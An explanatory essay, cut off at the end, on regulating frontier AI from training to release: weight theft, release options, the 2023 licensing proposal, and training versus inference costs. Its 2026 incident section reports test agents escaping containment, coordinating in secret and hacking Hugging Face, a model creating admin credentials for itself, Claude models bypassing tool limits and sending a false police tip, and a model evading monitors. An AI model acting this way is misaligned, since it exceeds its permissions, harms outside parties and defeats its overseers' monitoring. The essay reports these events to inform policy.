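# Regulating AI in development and in deployment, and why unauthorised access to trained models is hard to prevent

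## How a model is built, released and run

A large AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a set of files containing billions of numbers, called weights. A fairly short program uses these numbers to turn a user's text into a reply. Finding good values for the weights takes a company months of work, a great many specialised chips and, for the leading models, hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished files requires none of these, and anyone who has the files and suitable hardware can run the model, with or without the company's permission. This complicates regulation, because a rule that applies only once a company puts its model on sale may take effect after someone else already has a copy.

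### Weights, training and inference

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a model as layers of simple processing nodes, loosely inspired by neurons, with connections of varying strength between them. The strength of each connection is called a weight, and is set by training rather than by hand.

Training a language model usually starts with predicting text. The model receives some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next (a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word). Let *p* be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is *L* = −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. For each weight *w*, the training software calculates how *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, written ∂*L*/∂*w*,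 and replaces *w* with *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small number that sets the step size. Each step hardly changes the model, but developers repeat it over an immense quantity of text, and the model gradually learns grammar, facts and how to write code. Developers call the amount of calculation compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a basic arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication.

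Inference means running the trained model to produce output. The calculation is the same as in training up to the prediction, then stops without correcting errors or changing the weights. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, the surrounding software has normally saved some text and fed it back in with the next question. Newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more compute per answer but doesn't change the weights either. A copy of the files therefore works exactly as well as the original and keeps working without the developer's help.

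### One model from plan to retirement

Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train the model on prediction, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then adjusts the model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Engineers combine the model with filters, tools and an interface, release it, and keep monitoring and updating it. In practice, these steps overlap and repeat.

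GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a well-documented example of this process. OpenAI based its planning on its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. It judged early on that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at that level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

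In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, AI agents taking a test of hacking skill compromised a third party's systems. Astra was not one of those agents, but OpenAI afterwards paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the isolation of its training infrastructure and expanded monitoring. It kept a large reinforcement learning run paused for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

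Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have contained the answers, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI also planted bait to see whether the model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Astra tried to in none of these tests, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56%. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also records that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to try.

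OpenAI required models of this class to pass an evaluation of their behaviour before employees could use them. It also encrypted the checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first gave a limited set of organisations access to Astra, with paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers due to follow within days. It kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Since release, OpenAI has run automatic monitoring whenever outside users have Astra operate tools.

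Developers also eventually withdraw hosted models, which users reach over a network while the developer or its partners keep the weights. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page schedules the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for removal from its developer service on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after release.

In regulation, deployment usually begins when outsiders can use a model, and everything earlier is development. Astra's deployment therefore began on 3 September, if the earlier attacks that outsiders made on the model at OpenAI's request count as testing rather than deployment.

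### Why internal use blurs the line

A company's staff may use a model for serious work well before its release. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the model's *System Card* (2026) on 7 April. During such a period the model still counts as in development, but it is already writing code, analysing experiments and perhaps helping to build its successor. OpenAI, for example, gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training.

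Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use can be riskier than public use of the same model. Companies often give researchers "helpful-only" versions, which are trained to comply with any request. Companies may also let an internal system read private code, change experimental code or launch training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do. Regulators can learn about public use from user reports, independent research and news coverage, but they know only what the company discloses about internal use. Kwon and Casper attribute the problem to product law, which assumes that a firm finishes a product before selling it and that the danger starts with the sale.

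In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly include internal use. They also expect the most advanced systems to appear first, and in some cases only, inside the companies that make them. They base this forecast largely on commercial incentives and statements by company heads, and acknowledge that little is publicly known about how companies use their models internally.

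### Forms of access

A developer can release a model in several ways. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options from fully closed to fully open and observes that each move towards openness makes outside research easier and control harder. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) adds that a developer makes several choices at once, about which parts of a model to share, what people may do with them, and who those people are. Anthropic has released one model in two forms on this principle. Claude Fable 5 is generally available and blocks work in high-risk fields such as biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant blocks lifted and is available to a small number of trusted partners.

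With **no outside access**, the developer sees all use and can alter or delete the model at will. The public may not know that the model exists. Google's image generator Imagen was at first a milder case, because Google had announced it but not opened it to outside users.

**Selected partners** usually use a model on the developer's servers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting this way because the developer can still update or shut down every running copy with little disruption. This control depends largely on partners connecting to the model rather than receiving its files. Once a developer hands over files, as Solaiman points out, it cannot fully monitor whether a recipient passes them on. Weights can also leak during a staged release. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending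 to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

A **public hosted service** is open to anyone who signs up, through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests. The developer can log requests, limit their number, close accounts and tighten safeguards overnight. For example, OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. The developer can also withdraw the model, but not the text that users have already received. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing its main models but reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic apologised to customers in 2026 for a break in service after it launched Fable 5.

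**Hosted fine-tuning** lets customers influence a model's weights without receiving the files. The customer uploads examples, and the developer runs the extra training on its own machines and keeps the altered model there. The developer can inspect the examples and switch off the altered model. But it is less certain what it is hosting, because the new training may strengthen an ability that nobody tested in the original. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027, although their tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

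Releasing **downloadable weights** ends the developer's control over the copies. People who download an open-weight model can study it, adapt it to a neglected language, keep confidential data on their own computers, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer does not see which of these they do. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Websites that host models can take one down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misusers, though a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. Hardware is also a barrier, since the largest models do not fit on a home computer, but anybody can rent computing power.

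### Three kinds of unauthorised access

People speak loosely of "stealing a model" when they may mean any of three acts, which leave the developer in very different positions.

Stealing a model's weights, known as exfiltration, is the most serious form of unauthorised access. Like someone who downloads open weights, the thief can run the model without monitoring and remove its safeguards, but the developer may have judged the stolen model too dangerous to release. The weights can get out through an outside hacker, an employee or a careless partner, and they are worth stealing as soon as training produces a useful model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which distinguishes theft from leaks, reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a victim may not notice a theft or may choose not to disclose it. RAND, an American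 research organisation, has defined five security levels for judging how well a company guards against weight theft.

Someone can use a hosted model without permission, and without obtaining its files, by borrowing a password, giving a false identity or getting into a partner's account. Because the weights stay in place, the developer can find the intruder in its logs and cut off access, though this does not undo harm already done. A "jailbreak", in which a legitimate user words a request to get round the safeguards, is a different problem, because that person had permission to use the model and misused it.

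A developer can imitate a stronger model through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher". Companies routinely do this with their own models, but it is unauthorised when the teacher belongs to someone else who forbids it. The imitator never obtains the original weights and gets only some of the teacher's abilities, but the new weights belong to the imitator, and closing the account that collected the answers does not erase them. In March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model with answers from an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and also describes how capabilities spread without any unauthorised access. Two years after Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, other researchers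 had built and published a similarly capable model of their own.

### Three claims about regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* combines these facts into an argument that has shaped much of the later debate. It makes three claims, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others.

One view is that rules are needed both during development and after release. Anderljung and colleagues observe that a model can be stolen before it is deployed, and in the Hugging Face incident an outsider was harmed during a test. Rules on development alone would not be enough, because users and new tools bring out abilities that a model's developers never found. But rules on development also apply to research that may never lead to a dangerous product.

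For a single user with a single copy, running a model is "vastly cheaper" than making it, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one. The difference in cost is less obvious for a service with millions of users, or for reasoning models that do a great deal of calculation for each answer.

The remaining claim, that a model's spread is hard to reverse, is strongest for weights that anyone can download and weakest for a hosted model, which its developer can switch off. Stolen weights and distilled copies fall in between, depending on how many people hold them and whether those people share them further.

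## The 2023 proposal to regulate frontier AI from training to release

Many of the AI rules in force or under discussion in 2023 dealt with particular settings, such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues argued that such rules would not address some of the most serious dangers from the most capable models, and that governments should oversee those models from before training until well after release. Several of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and not all 24 endorsed every claim.

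The proposal defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Such a model might evade human control by deception, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition says "could" because the authors did not think any model in 2023 had such abilities, and they wanted rules in place before one did. It leaves out narrow programs, such as one that only designs toxic molecules. The maker of such a program normally knows what it can do, so more targeted laws can deal with it.

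### Three problems that make each other worse

The argument begins with the difficulty of knowing what a model can do. A model's overall error falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Researchers have seen this with arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, although others dispute how real the jumps are. The argument doesn't depend on these jumps, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task. For example, users discovered only after release that models solve more problems when told to reason step by step, and a model with a calculator and a search engine can do more than the same model alone. Tests that find no dangerous capabilities are therefore only weak evidence that a model has none.

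Safeguards on a released model can also fail. Users keep finding new jailbreaks, and outsiders can hide instructions in text the model reads. An email assistant, for example, might obey a stranger's message and send out its owner's private data. Harmful requests also often look innocent. A company and a propagandist who both want persuasive copy may type identical words, and the developer cannot tell them apart during training.

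Models also spread. Anderljung and colleagues collected five examples of how long this took.

| Original model | What followed | How it spread | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (NVIDIA), which generates faces | Anyone could run the model | Open release | Immediate |
| LLaMA (Meta) | Users posted the weights online | Leak | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Alpaca (Stanford) | Imitation | About 3 months |
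| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Gopher (DeepMind) | A rival's own model | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | OpenFold | Independent reproduction | About 2 years |

The authors warn that these examples are not necessarily typical and that some of the spread was harmless or useful. The times also measure different things. The StyleGAN time is counted from February 2019, when NVIDIA open-sourced the model, two months after first describing it. Fake social media accounts with StyleGAN faces turned up later that year. Gopher came from a large laboratory that could afford to train its own model, so it shows how fast a rival can catch up but is little evidence of how fast criminals could. Alpaca was less capable than the model it imitated. The table is good evidence that abilities spread within a couple of years, but weaker evidence about who gets them.

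Each of these problems might be manageable without the others. If developers could predict every dangerous ability, they could guard against it before release. If safeguards always worked, it would matter less that a model could do harm, and if models did not spread, the developer could withdraw one that turned out to be dangerous. Together, the problems mean that a developer may release a dangerous ability without knowing it and fail to contain it, and the ability may then reach people whom no regulator supervises. A banking regulator can tell banks how to use AI, but it cannot control a criminal who has a copy of the weights. The paper concludes that governments have to intervene during development, at release and afterwards.

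### Standards, visibility and compliance

One of the proposal's three building blocks is a process for writing safety standards. Developers, academics, ethics and safety specialists and consumer representatives would work out good practice, which governments could later make compulsory. Reliable tests for dangerous abilities hardly existed in 2023, so the proposal recommends public funding to create them.

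Regulators also need to see what companies are doing. Companies could disclose information voluntarily or because the law requires it, auditors could inspect them, and the law could protect employees who report dangers. But a regulator that holds the technical details of every leading model is an attractive target for spies. Under the proposal, it would collect only the information it clearly needs and delete it on a schedule.

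A government can start with voluntary certification to get companies to comply, but the authors expect this to be too weak on its own. It can then let an authority fine offenders, publish their names and bar them from the market. The strictest option is to require a licence. The authors would reserve licences for activities that could cause large-scale harm and where other methods look inadequate, and they think licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

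A licence to release a model would work much like approval for a new drug, but a licence to develop one is less familiar. The authors justify development licences by the risks of leaks and internal use before release, and add that companies may never sell some models, using them instead to develop other products. A licensed developer might have to protect its weights against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before starting a training run. The authors found precedents in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and where most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

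### What developers would have to do at each stage

Before training, a developer would try to predict the new model's abilities from experiments on smaller versions. It would also avoid large jumps in training compute, which a standard could define as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model already known to be safe.

The proposal calls for testing checkpoints during training as well as the finished model, in case a dangerous ability appears partway through. The tests should cover what the model can do, including whether it can deceive the people testing it, and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. The risk a model adds depends on what people can already do without it. If instructions for a weapon are easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little danger.

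Outside experts would then examine the model, with enough time and access to do more than a superficial check. The result would decide how the developer may release it:

- A model with no severe risks needs no extra restrictions.
- If testers find no severe risk but remain unsure, the developer limits who can receive the weights and watches the model closely for a period such as 12 months.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer checks customers' identities, restricts fine-tuning and blocks certain applications.
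- If nobody can reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer keeps the model unreleased, guards it against theft and considers deleting it.

After release, the developer would repeat the assessment in a lighter form regularly, perhaps every three months, and before any large update. It would also need to be able to withdraw the model at short notice.

### Harm before release in 2026

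The case for regulating AI development depends on models being able to cause harm before release. In 2023 such harm was mostly a forecast, but it happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release model", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but described it as internal-only in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August after a long investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. It was OpenAI's latest public model at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), but it ran with reduced safeguards for the test.

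OpenAI had set its agents 898 hacking problems to solve inside a closed environment. Many of the problems may have been impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Without OpenAI's permission, the agents found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, and they looked for the answers elsewhere. They got into Hugging Face's systems, ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents recognised that this was wrong and refused to join in. Others had doubts but carried on when another agent told them to.

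OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models only on 20 July. OpenAI later concluded that its existing system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. The version inside the company was also far more dangerous than it would have been as a product. With the software and instructions that surround the public ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure on the same test fell by a factor of more than 100.

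Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal OpenAI model, from the same family as Astra, created administrator credentials for itself in a separate test. The break-in prompted new calls for curbs on AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026).

The incident supports the claim that harm can come before release. A rule that began at release would never have applied to the research model. But the incident also exposes a difficulty in the 2023 proposal, because the agents caused the harm during the kind of test that the proposal recommends. Anderljung and colleagues did list "safe to perform" among the qualities that future tests should have. A law that required companies to test for dangerous abilities but not to isolate and monitor the tests could make such accidents more common.

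Anthropic had similar accidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained access to outside systems during tests before release. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told it was a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a case from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that the company's first search of about 141,000 records had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It did not discover the January case until August, so requiring companies to report incidents will achieve little unless they also look for them.

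Outside testers can have accidents too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

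Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder events that had little to do with hacking exercises. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and got round limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic told the agencies and the White House, and judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

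People outside the company may see that judgement differently. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, after Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police responded that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 the year before, so the case shows that a company's own use of a model can harm outsiders, but it is not an example of harm before release. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

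An unreleased model can also produce dangerous knowledge while doing what its developer wants. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

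Nobody has reported any harm from this discovery, and it gave defenders more time. But it makes theft before release more serious, because someone who stole such a model might be able to find the same weaknesses without telling anyone. The companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models. None of the 2026 incidents involved a theft of weights. They confirm that a model can do harm before release, but the claim that someone might steal one before release still rests on reasoning about how valuable the files are and how easy they are to copy.

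### Approval before training

Anderljung and colleagues suggest that regulators could also require a licence to develop the most dangerous models. *Certified Safe* (2024) goes further and proposes that developers should need a regulator's permission before they start training any model above a high compute threshold. This is a form of approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that it is safe.

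This is modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication, despite more than ten million flights a year. The report also draws on the history of drug regulation. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. From 1938 companies had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but the regulator had only 60 days to refuse it. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after another drug caused birth defects, mainly abroad.

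Under the proposed scheme, the developer first applies for a training authorisation. The developer describes the planned model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will grow during training and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place. While monitoring the training, the regulator lists the conditions that the model must meet before release, and the developer designs an experiment to test each one. The developer runs the experiments after training. If the results satisfy the regulator, it issues a document that sets out how the developer may release the model and what the developer must keep doing afterwards.

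*Certified Safe* argues that AI suits regulation from training to release because few companies can afford to train the largest models and they all follow roughly the same steps. It also names serious obstacles. A company might use a model internally without approval. Nobody has a complete list of conditions that would make a model safe to release, or reliable experiments to test them. A compute threshold may cover harmless models, and the paperwork could slow American innovation.

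The most important weakness in the aircraft comparison is that aviation regulators know reasonably well what makes a plane crash and how to test for it, while AI developers are still discovering what their models can do. The Hugging Face break-in also happened during an experiment that an approval scheme might have required. A training authorisation could still have helped if its conditions had included monitoring internal tests as closely as public products. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for its more capable models without a regulator requiring it.

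### Regulating uses instead of models

Critics of this approach would rather regulate how people use AI. A general-purpose model has many harmless uses, and the same ability can be helpful or harmful depending on who uses it and why. Regulators of medicine, banking and transport already understand the harms in their fields. If these regulators set the rules, researchers can train models freely, and nobody has to guess what a model might do. The British government took a similar view in 2023, when it wrote that the risks of AI "depend principally on the context of its application".

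Anderljung and colleagues accept that context matters and that rules for particular industries are useful, but they argue that such rules work on people a regulator can find. A hospital will follow a rule about diagnostic software because it wants to stay open, but a terrorist or a hostile government will not. For harms that no later penalty can repair, a rule on use takes effect after the damage is done.

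The Hugging Face incident narrows the disagreement. No customer misused anything, so rules for customers would not have helped. But a supporter of use-based regulation could classify testing a model's hacking skills as a dangerous use and regulate it, whoever does the testing and whether or not the model is for sale. In effect, this would be a rule on development. Its advantage is that it would cover a specific activity instead of every large model, but a regulator would have to think of each dangerous activity in advance.

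Anderljung and colleagues concede that their system assumes training stays expensive. If millions of people could build a dangerous model, no regulator could license them all, and governments would do better to regulate uses and strengthen society's defences. They want some of these defences even if training stays expensive, such as having companies that make DNA to order check each order for dangerous sequences.

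### Small developers and large ones

Any licensing system favours companies that can afford lawyers, testers and security staff. If approval cost $10 million per model, it would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 10% to that of a $100 million one. Established companies may also help write the rules, because they have much of the expertise. Some of their employees co-wrote the 2023 paper, which will not ease concerns about industry influence. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could concentrate power, let industry capture regulators and let governments abuse licensing.

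The proposal would exempt smaller models, for instance those trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and subsidise smaller organisations that have to comply. Small companies that build products on someone else's model are also expected to benefit, since the original developer would have dealt with many of the risks. This is a fair answer to concerns about the burden on most small companies. It is less adequate for a new competitor that wants to build a frontier model itself, because the competitor would lose the exemption just as it became a serious rival. Subsidies could cover its fees, but it might still spend months waiting for permission.

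The exemption also leaves a gap, because someone could take an openly released model just below the threshold and train it further until it crosses it. The authors suggest closing this gap with light requirements for the open release of models within a factor of ten or a hundred of the threshold, which would bring some of the smaller developers that the exemption was meant to spare back under regulation.

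### Judging a model that does not yet exist

The 2023 proposal would regulate frontier AI from training onward, but if dangerous abilities appear without warning, a regulator cannot reliably tell before training which models will have them. Anderljung and colleagues admit that no rigorous method exists and do not commit to a definition.

A compute threshold is the simplest substitute. A developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use, the number is objective, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through. A regulator could lower the threshold over time. It could instead exempt any model that looks weaker than one already known to be safe, but a smaller model with better data or a new training method may be stronger in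 some unexpected way.

A regulator can, however, decide whether to permit training without predicting the result. Before training starts, it can check whether a company protects its weights, isolates its tests, monitors its models and has someone with the authority to stop a run. It can then judge the model as training goes on. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating abilities at checkpoints for this reason, which would also show how predictable the training is.

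The OpenAI investigation gives this reply some support. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had increased as the run progressed. Nobody could have predicted this from the plan for the model, but monitoring for it could have detected it developing before the July tests. However, OpenAI had improved its monitors to catch behaviour it already knew about, and a regulator watching a new run would not know so precisely what to look for.

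### If models spread anyway

The proliferation problem can also be used to argue against the proposal. If rivals reproduce a new model within a year or two, restricting its release may only deprive honest users of it while everyone else waits a little longer. The companies sometimes make similar arguments. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face break-in. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Strict rules in one country might also drive developers to another.

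Restrictions also have drawbacks for defenders. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own machines to help respond to the break-in. A rule that kept capable models from the public might have left the company with fewer options.

The main reply is that a delay can be worth having. Suppose defenders need time *M* to protect themselves against a new ability and rivals need time *D* to reproduce it. If the developer releases the model at once, defenders are exposed for all of *M*. If it holds the model back and warns them immediately, they are exposed only for *M* − *D*, or not at all if *D* is longer than *M*. Security researchers already work this way when they keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it, and Anderljung and colleagues draw the same comparison.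 Anthropic and OpenAI are doing the same with their cryptographic findings, continuing the research but withholding the methods while people replace the vulnerable systems. The delay achieves very little if nobody uses the time to prepare.

To deal with companies moving abroad, the 2023 proposal suggests applying the rules to any model offered to people in a country, wherever its developer trained it. This gives a developer that wants those customers a reason to comply. It works less well for a model that its developer never sells, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face, because a government cannot threaten to keep that model off the market. The government would need authority over the place where the company trains and tests the model.

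## The cost of training DeepSeek-V3 and the cost of running it

The 2023 proposal depends partly on the claim that running a model costs far less than making it. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test of this claim. Newer models have overtaken it, but DeepSeek published how much data it used, how many chips it had and how long they ran. Most leading companies keep these figures secret.

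### The final training run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. It used 2,048 H800 GPUs, a version of NVIDIA's leading AI chip made for the Chinese market. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or a little under two months. DeepSeek used another 119,000 GPU-hours to teach the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. It assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which puts the total cost at $5.576 million.

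This is the cost of renting chips for the final run. It leaves out salaries, earlier research and the smaller experiments that DeepSeek used to choose the model's design and data. It also leaves out the cost of developing R1, another DeepSeek model, whose material was used to improve DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. A rival who wanted to reproduce DeepSeek-V3 would have to pay for at least one run of this size, and probably for some failed attempts. Someone who copied the trained model's files would avoid these costs.

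### Counting the operations

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Most of its layers contain 257 small networks called experts. One expert processes every token, and the model selects eight of the other 256 based on the token. This design, called a "mixture of experts", lets a model store a lot of knowledge without using every weight for each token.

For each token, the model multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. These are two operations per weight, so a model with *N* active weights needs about 2*N* operations to read or write a token. Training also requires calculating how to correct each weight, which takes about another 4*N* operations per token, so training on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations in total. Epoch AI, a research group, uses both approximations in *Trading Off Compute in Training and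 Inference* (2023).

For DeepSeek-V3, they give:

- Training: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Writing one token: 2 × 37 billion = 74 billion FLOP
- Training divided by one token: 6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* ≈ 44 trillion tokens

The size of the model cancels out, so by this estimate, training any model on *D* tokens takes as much compute as having it write 3*D* tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 33 trillion English words, or some 330 million long books. A person who had the model write 100,000 tokens a day would need more than a million years to use as much compute as the training did.

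The approximations leave out the work of comparing each token with the text before it, which grows as the text gets longer. They also leave out post-training, which took little of DeepSeek-V3's training compute but can take a lot in newer models.

A more serious problem is that each operation costs more when a model is writing for one person than when it is being trained. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to fetch billions of weights from memory, so they are idle much of the time. DeepSeek's training averaged about 340 trillion operations per second on each GPU. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of the model-running software vLLM, reports that a newer and larger model, Kimi K3, wrote 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 GPUs. That is only about 1.5 trillion useful operations per second on each GPU, although the chips were newer. The speed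 rose to 370 tokens per second when a small model drafted several tokens at a time for the large one to check.

Even if an operation cost a lone user 200 times as much as it costs a company training a model, the money spent training DeepSeek-V3 would still pay for about 220 billion tokens, far more than one person could ever read.

### One server is enough

The model may need any of its experts for the next token, so all 671 billion weights have to be in memory even though most are idle at any moment. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) calculates that the weights take up 1,250 GB at 16 bits each. At 8 bits each, the precision DeepSeek used for much of the training, they need about half as much. This would nearly fill eight H800s, which have 80 GB each, and leave little room for the text the model is working on. Eight of NVIDIA's later H200s have 1,128 GB in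 total, which is ample. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a Bulgarian supercomputer, explains how to run an even larger model on a single server with eight H200s.

Eight GPUs would have needed about 40 years to complete the 2.788 million GPU-hours of training. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour, renting eight GPUs costs $384 a day. Even if H200s cost three times as much, the budget for the final training run would cover 13 years of renting an eight-GPU server.

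### A leading open-weight model of 2026

Open-weight models have since become larger. In October, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first among open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind the best proprietary models. Moonshot AI released the weights at the beginning of November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

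Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Both models have 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Because they are the same size, K3.1 Pro should need roughly the same hardware as K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports 104 billion active weights, so each token takes nearly three times as much computation as one from DeepSeek-V3.

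Kimi K3 still runs on one server. The vLLM developers recommend eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs or eight of AMD's MI355X, and note that the model barely fits on the NVIDIA server. It needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. The model's files total 1.56 terabytes (Spheron, 2026), which fits on an ordinary portable hard drive. In November, Spheron, which rents out GPUs, charged $53.92 an hour for eight B300s, or about $1,300 a day, at its rate for spare capacity. It offered 32 older H100s, which can also run the model, for $70.40 an hour.

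This is too expensive for most hobbyists, but many small businesses could afford it for a week. Running a model well for many people takes more equipment. Northflank (2026), a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommended at least 64 chips for Kimi K3.

### One copy or millions of users

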